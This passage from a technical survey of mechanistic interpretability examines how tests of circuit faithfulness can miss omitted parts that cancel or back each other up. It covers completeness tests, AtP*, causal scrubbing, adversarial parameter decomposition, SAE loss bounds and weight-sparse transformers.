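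Much of the gain may come from features becoming active more often in general. In a separate check, the share of rare features that stayed active on the correct paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755. But the share active on a paraphrase of an unrelated passage also rose, from 0.452 to 0.507, so the features became only slightly better at distinguishing the two. The method raised the sensitivity of rare features by 1.7 percentage points in Qwen2.5-1.5B but lowered it by 0.8 points in Gemma 2 9B, a drop within the variation between training runs.

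## Testing all the omitted parts together

The parts that a circuit leaves out can be large and still cancel, just as a feature's new coefficient and the change in the reconstruction error can nearly cancel when the feature crosses the selection cutoff. Suppose a model's output is a + b − c, with a = 1 and b = c = 5, so the output is 1. Setting both b and c to zero leaves it at 1, but setting only c to zero raises it to 6, and setting only b to zero lowers it to −4. A circuit made of a alone reproduces the output exactly, but it leaves out the two largest contributions, so nobody could use it to predict the output when only one of them changes.

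The usual faithfulness test removes everything outside the circuit at once, so it checks only one combination of omitted parts, out of about a million when there are 20 parts. The risk also depends on how researchers choose the circuit. If they use attribution scores, they would keep b and c, because each has an effect of 5 on its own, but if they search for the smallest set of parts that gives the right output, they would drop both.

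### Removing subsets

The original study of indirect object identification (IOI) used a second test, called completeness. For a circuit C in a model M, it removes the same subset K of the circuit's parts from both and compares the results:

incompleteness(K) = |m(C without K) − m(M without K)|

Here m is the margin between the correct name and the other name. The difference should be small for every K. This test is good at finding backups, because removing a part that has a backup outside the circuit damages the circuit but not the model. But it misses the cancellation. Removing a from a + b − c leaves 0 in both the circuit and the model, so the circuit passes. The IOI circuit has 26 attention heads and about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all, so the researchers sampled and searched them. The search found some subsets where the circuit and the model still differed substantially.

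The completeness test removes parts of the circuit, whereas Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in AtP*, tested the parts with low attribution scores. They first reduced two kinds of error in the scores. The first occurs when attention is close to 0 or 1, where the gradient is nearly zero and misses the effect of a large change. The second occurs when a part affects the output by several routes whose gradients cancel. To detect cancellation, they calculated the scores once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaged the absolute values. If two routes contribute +5 and −4.9, the ordinary score is 0.1, but blocking either route leaves the other's full contribution. Two of the neurons this method recovered in Pythia-12B had direct effects on the output 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. The median ratio among neurons and other parts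 with a direct effect was 0.77.

These corrections don't guarantee that the scores catch everything, so the researchers also patched random subsets of parts. For each part, they calculated

estimated effect = average effect of subsets with the part − average effect of subsets without it

If effects add up, the other parts contribute equally to both averages and cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The researchers then assumed that at least one low-scoring part had an effect of size θ or more, and found the smallest θ for which they could rule this out with, say, 99% confidence. That θ is an upper bound on any effect they missed.

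They tried this in Pythia-12B after setting aside the 1,024 highest-scoring parts. In one test, they found the largest missed effect fairly early. In another, there was no large missed effect, and the bound kept falling as they sampled more subsets.

The method would detect b and c in the cancellation example, because subsets containing b lower the output by 5 more on average than subsets without it. It is worse at detecting redundancy, because the bound covers only the effects of single parts and assumes that these effects add up. In the earlier example of max(a, b) with a = b = 1, patching a lowers the output only if b is in the same subset. If each part enters a subset with probability *p*, the estimated effect of a is therefore −*p*. With *p* = 0.01, the redundancy would be very hard to detect.

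### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, also tests claims about the parts an explanation keeps. Researchers state what each part represents, then replace its activation with one from another input that is the same in that respect. Suppose they claim that a neuron represents only whether a string began with a single or a double quotation mark. Replacing its activation on one single-quoted string with its activation on another should then not hurt performance. If performance drops, the neuron carries other information that the model uses.

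The test applies to labels as well as circuits. If a label describes a feature only as active, researchers can swap a strong activation for a weak one and see whether the difference in strength affects the model's behavior.

Causal scrubbing replaces activations in parts outside the explanation with activations from unrelated inputs. Suppose b and c are always equal but vary from input to input. If both replacements come from the same input, b and c still cancel. If b comes from an input where it is 7 and c from one where it is 2, the output becomes 1 + 7 − 2 = 6. Researchers can therefore miss the cancellation if they draw one replacement input for all the omitted parts, but can detect it if they draw a separate input for each.

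### Training against adversarial ablation

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, built the search for harmful combinations into training. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), divides up a model's weights instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each term u_c v_cᵀ is a subcomponent that reads an activation along the direction v_c and writes the result along u_c. The matrix Δ contains what the subcomponents leave out, and training keeps it small.

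A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, as a number *g* between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)·r

where *r* can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with *g* = 1 always stays at full strength. One with *g* = 0 may be at full strength, absent or anywhere in between, and the model's output should be nearly the same in every case. Since nobody can test every combination of *r*, training uses some random values and some that an optimizer has chosen to do as much damage as possible. Further penalties push down the number of important subcomponents and discourage any one of them from being important too often.

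In the cancellation example, scaling b and c this way gives an output of 1 + 5m_b − 5m_c. Random scaling gives the right output on average, with a standard deviation of about 2. An adversary can push the output to −4 or 6. Passing the adversarial test requires counting both b and c as important, even though removing them together would not change the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices into about 10,000 active subcomponents. On average, 205 of these were important at each token. The table shows how well the model predicted text when they kept different sets of subcomponents and left out Δ. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

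| Subcomponents kept | Loss (nats) | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with the rest scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Removing the subcomponents judged unimportant did more damage than scaling them at random, so together they still help the predictions. Even so, these results compare well with those of OpenAI's largest SAE for GPT-4, which recovered 10% of compute while replacing only one layer. The two models are too different for a precise comparison.

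The adversary did much more damage, which grew with the number of optimization steps. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents are therefore worse than guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens, which would give a KL divergence of at most 10.8 nats. Adversarial training made these combinations harder to find but did not eliminate them.

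VPD was also less sensitive than transcoders to changes in the test. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders to match the model's output, the best ones raised the loss by about 0.23 nats, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But these transcoders received activations from the unmodified model. When the activations contained the errors of earlier transcoders, transcoders trained this way raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 nats. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 under every procedure. One weakness is that VPD's decomposition is not unique, since training from a different random seed produced rather different subcomponents.

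### Graphs pruned with and without an adversary

To explain single predictions, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and looked for the smallest set that would predict a chosen token. In one version of the search, the prediction had to hold under both random and adversarial scaling of the omitted subcomponents. In the other, it only had to hold when those subcomponents were removed, as in most work on circuits.

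For "The princess lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table shows the probability of "her" with each graph.

| Pruning method | Subcomponents | Omitted ones removed | Omitted ones scaled at random | Omitted ones scaled by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Without an adversary | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

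The results were similar for "The prince lost", where the graphs had 160 and 6 subcomponents, and for a closing angle bracket after "< u , v", where they had 158 and 14. Random scaling was not a good substitute for the adversary. When the researchers pruned the princess graph with random scaling alone, 14 subcomponents remained, and an adversary could still reduce the probability of "her" below 0.0005.

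The small princess graph is easy to read. One path carries the femaleness of "princess" to the next word, and the other detects the verb "lost" and promotes a pronoun. Both paths are also among the strongest in the large graph, and the six subcomponents still predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". So the small graph identifies a real part of the mechanism, but according to Bushnaq and colleagues, it leaves out the part that suppresses other predictions. Anyone who took it as the whole explanation would wrongly conclude that the other 144 subcomponents were unnecessary.

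On the bracket prompt, a researcher who tested the graph only by leaving out the omitted subcomponents would have wrongly concluded that layer 1 attention played no role. In the original model, removing the graph's layer 1 attention outputs at the token "v" cut the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. In the 158-part graph, removing the same outputs cut it to 0.021 when an adversary scaled the omitted subcomponents, but the probability stayed at about 1.000 when the researchers simply left those subcomponents out.

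Part of the difference in size comes from the penalty on the number of subcomponents, which for the princess graphs was about 11 times as strong without an adversary as with one. The bracket prompt allows a fairer comparison because the penalty was the same in both cases. Pruning against an adversary gave 162 subcomponents for the bracket prediction after "u", and pruning without one gave 14 for the prediction after "v". These are slightly different predictions, but the adversary evidently accounts for most of the difference in size.

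Bushnaq and colleagues also consider it a bad sign that small graphs often give the chosen token a higher probability than the model does. Their large graphs do this too, raising the probability from 0.586 to 1.000 when the omitted subcomponents are removed. The pruning optimizes for a high probability on the chosen token, not for matching the model's probability. Overconfidence therefore doesn't distinguish small graphs from large ones, although the adversarial test does.

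### How much robustness to require

A fair objection is that an adversary puts the model in states it never enters by itself. No ordinary input switches off one half of a canceling pair. A failure that appears only under such an intervention may reflect the intervention more than how the model works.

Interference makes this objection stronger. Suppose 100 inactive circuits each add a little noise to an output, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1. Together they add nothing, and scaling each one at random typically changes the output by about 0.3. An adversary can change it by 5 by removing only the negative ones. Most people would still say the model was not using those circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues agree that, for this reason, requiring complete robustness would be too strict.

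One of their two replies is to limit the adversary. In their main evaluation, it had to use the same scaling for a whole batch of texts, so it couldn't exploit noise that happened to line up on a single input. A combination that does damage across many texts points to a systematic fault in the decomposition. The graphs of single prompts had no batch, so there the adversary could control only subcomponents that were already important somewhere on the prompt.

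The other reply is that explanations need to fit together. A decomposition could have a separate component for every training example, each built to give the right output on that example alone. It would pass the usual test, since removing all the other components leaves the right answer, but it would be a lookup table and explain nothing. The adversary rules it out by switching other examples' components back on. More generally, if one set of parts explains one input and another set explains a second, a model containing both sets should work on both inputs. Otherwise, researchers can't combine explanations of single prompts into an explanation of the model.

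This second reply is a convincing argument for testing partial removal, but it doesn't establish how powerful the adversary should be. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest basing the adversary's strength on the changes researchers want to make. Someone who wants to delete a model's knowledge of biology, for example, needs to know that removing the relevant parts won't affect its knowledge of other subjects, but has little reason to worry about a combination that only hundreds of optimization steps could find.

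### A bound on the loss from SAE reconstructions

Searching for bad combinations can reveal a fault but can't prove there isn't one. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) derives a guarantee for a simpler case, where an SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation at one layer. The guarantee covers the average prediction loss on new text from the same source.

They run an SAE on calibration text and collect every feature that appears among the 64 strongest on any input. They then use only features from this pool on new text. Apart from sampling error, the bound is

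loss of the model ≤ loss with the pooled SAE + gap + Bη

The gap is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model with the full SAE. The share of new inputs that need a feature outside the pool is η, and B is the largest difference in loss that one input can produce. Every prediction is mixed equally with a uniform guess to keep B finite.

A direct measurement gives a much tighter bound on the model's loss. The purpose of going through the SAE is to test whether the bound stays informative, which Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal define as being below the loss of uniform guessing. Their stricter version of the bound, which allows for every possible pool of the same size, was informative for one layer in each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, with about 2,000 to 5,000 test sequences.

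In Llama-3-8B, the result depended heavily on the layer. The table gives the bound with unlimited test data. For comparison, uniform guessing gives 16.97 bits. Agreement is the share of cases in which the full SAE left the most likely next token unchanged.

| Layer | Loss with pooled SAE (bits) | Gap (bits) | η | Bound (bits) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.9% | 26.29 | 0.8% |
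| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 5.2% | 17.05 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 2.0% | 12.52 | 36.2% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 0.3% | 7.17 | 67.0% |

No amount of test data would make the bound informative at layers 4, 8, 12 or 16. Reconstructions were less accurate at the early layers, and the rest of the model amplified their errors more. In GPT-2 Small, the choice of layer mattered much less.

Layer 16 is just over the limit. Its SAE loss and gap add up to 16.17 bits, and the missing features add another 0.88. More calibration text might bring the total under the limit, since using eight times as much text at layer 30 reduced η from 25% to 0.3%. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also applied the same 64-feature rule to every SAE, whatever selection rule it was trained with, so some SAEs might do better with their own rule.

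The test is a low standard, since layer 20 passes even though the reconstruction changes the most likely token in almost two-thirds of cases. The guarantee also covers only removing the whole reconstruction error at once, so it would not reveal two parts of that error that cancel each other. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal limit their claim to predictive loss and don't claim that the features are meaningful or cause the model's behavior.

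### Transformers with few connections

Another approach is to train a model that has less to leave out. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This method also discards small values, but it does so during training, when the model can still adapt to their removal.

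They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the task loss at 0.15 when everything else was replaced with its average over the training data. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary dense model with the same pretraining loss. Removing the circuit and keeping everything else severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

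The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark. The circuit's main components have 41 connections, including the 9 it uses, so a person could plausibly check all of them. A circuit that counts nested brackets is harder to isolate. Its 6 main channels have 283 connections, and the attention channels and neurons that the simplified description leaves out have another 1,217.

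Gao and colleagues say that replacing the omitted parts with averages is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that any search for a small circuit probably underestimates what matters unless it includes an adversary. That criticism applies to the method used here, though there may be less to miss with so few connections.

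The bracket circuit also passed a test that removes nothing from the model. The circuit measures nesting depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Because the model was intact and the input was ordinary code, the objection about unnatural states doesn't apply. But the test supports only the part of the circuit that produced the prediction, and omitted parts could still matter on other inputs.

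Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as equally capable dense models, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser produces simpler circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce models that compete with the most capable ones.

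Weight-sparse models might still help explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense model, with linear maps between their activations, so that a change to one node in the sparse model could be translated into a change in the dense model. Changing the node for quotation type sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quote. Changing a second node, for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The translated changes affected the dense model's predictions, but these experiments did not measure how much of the dense model's own computation the sparse circuit leaves out.
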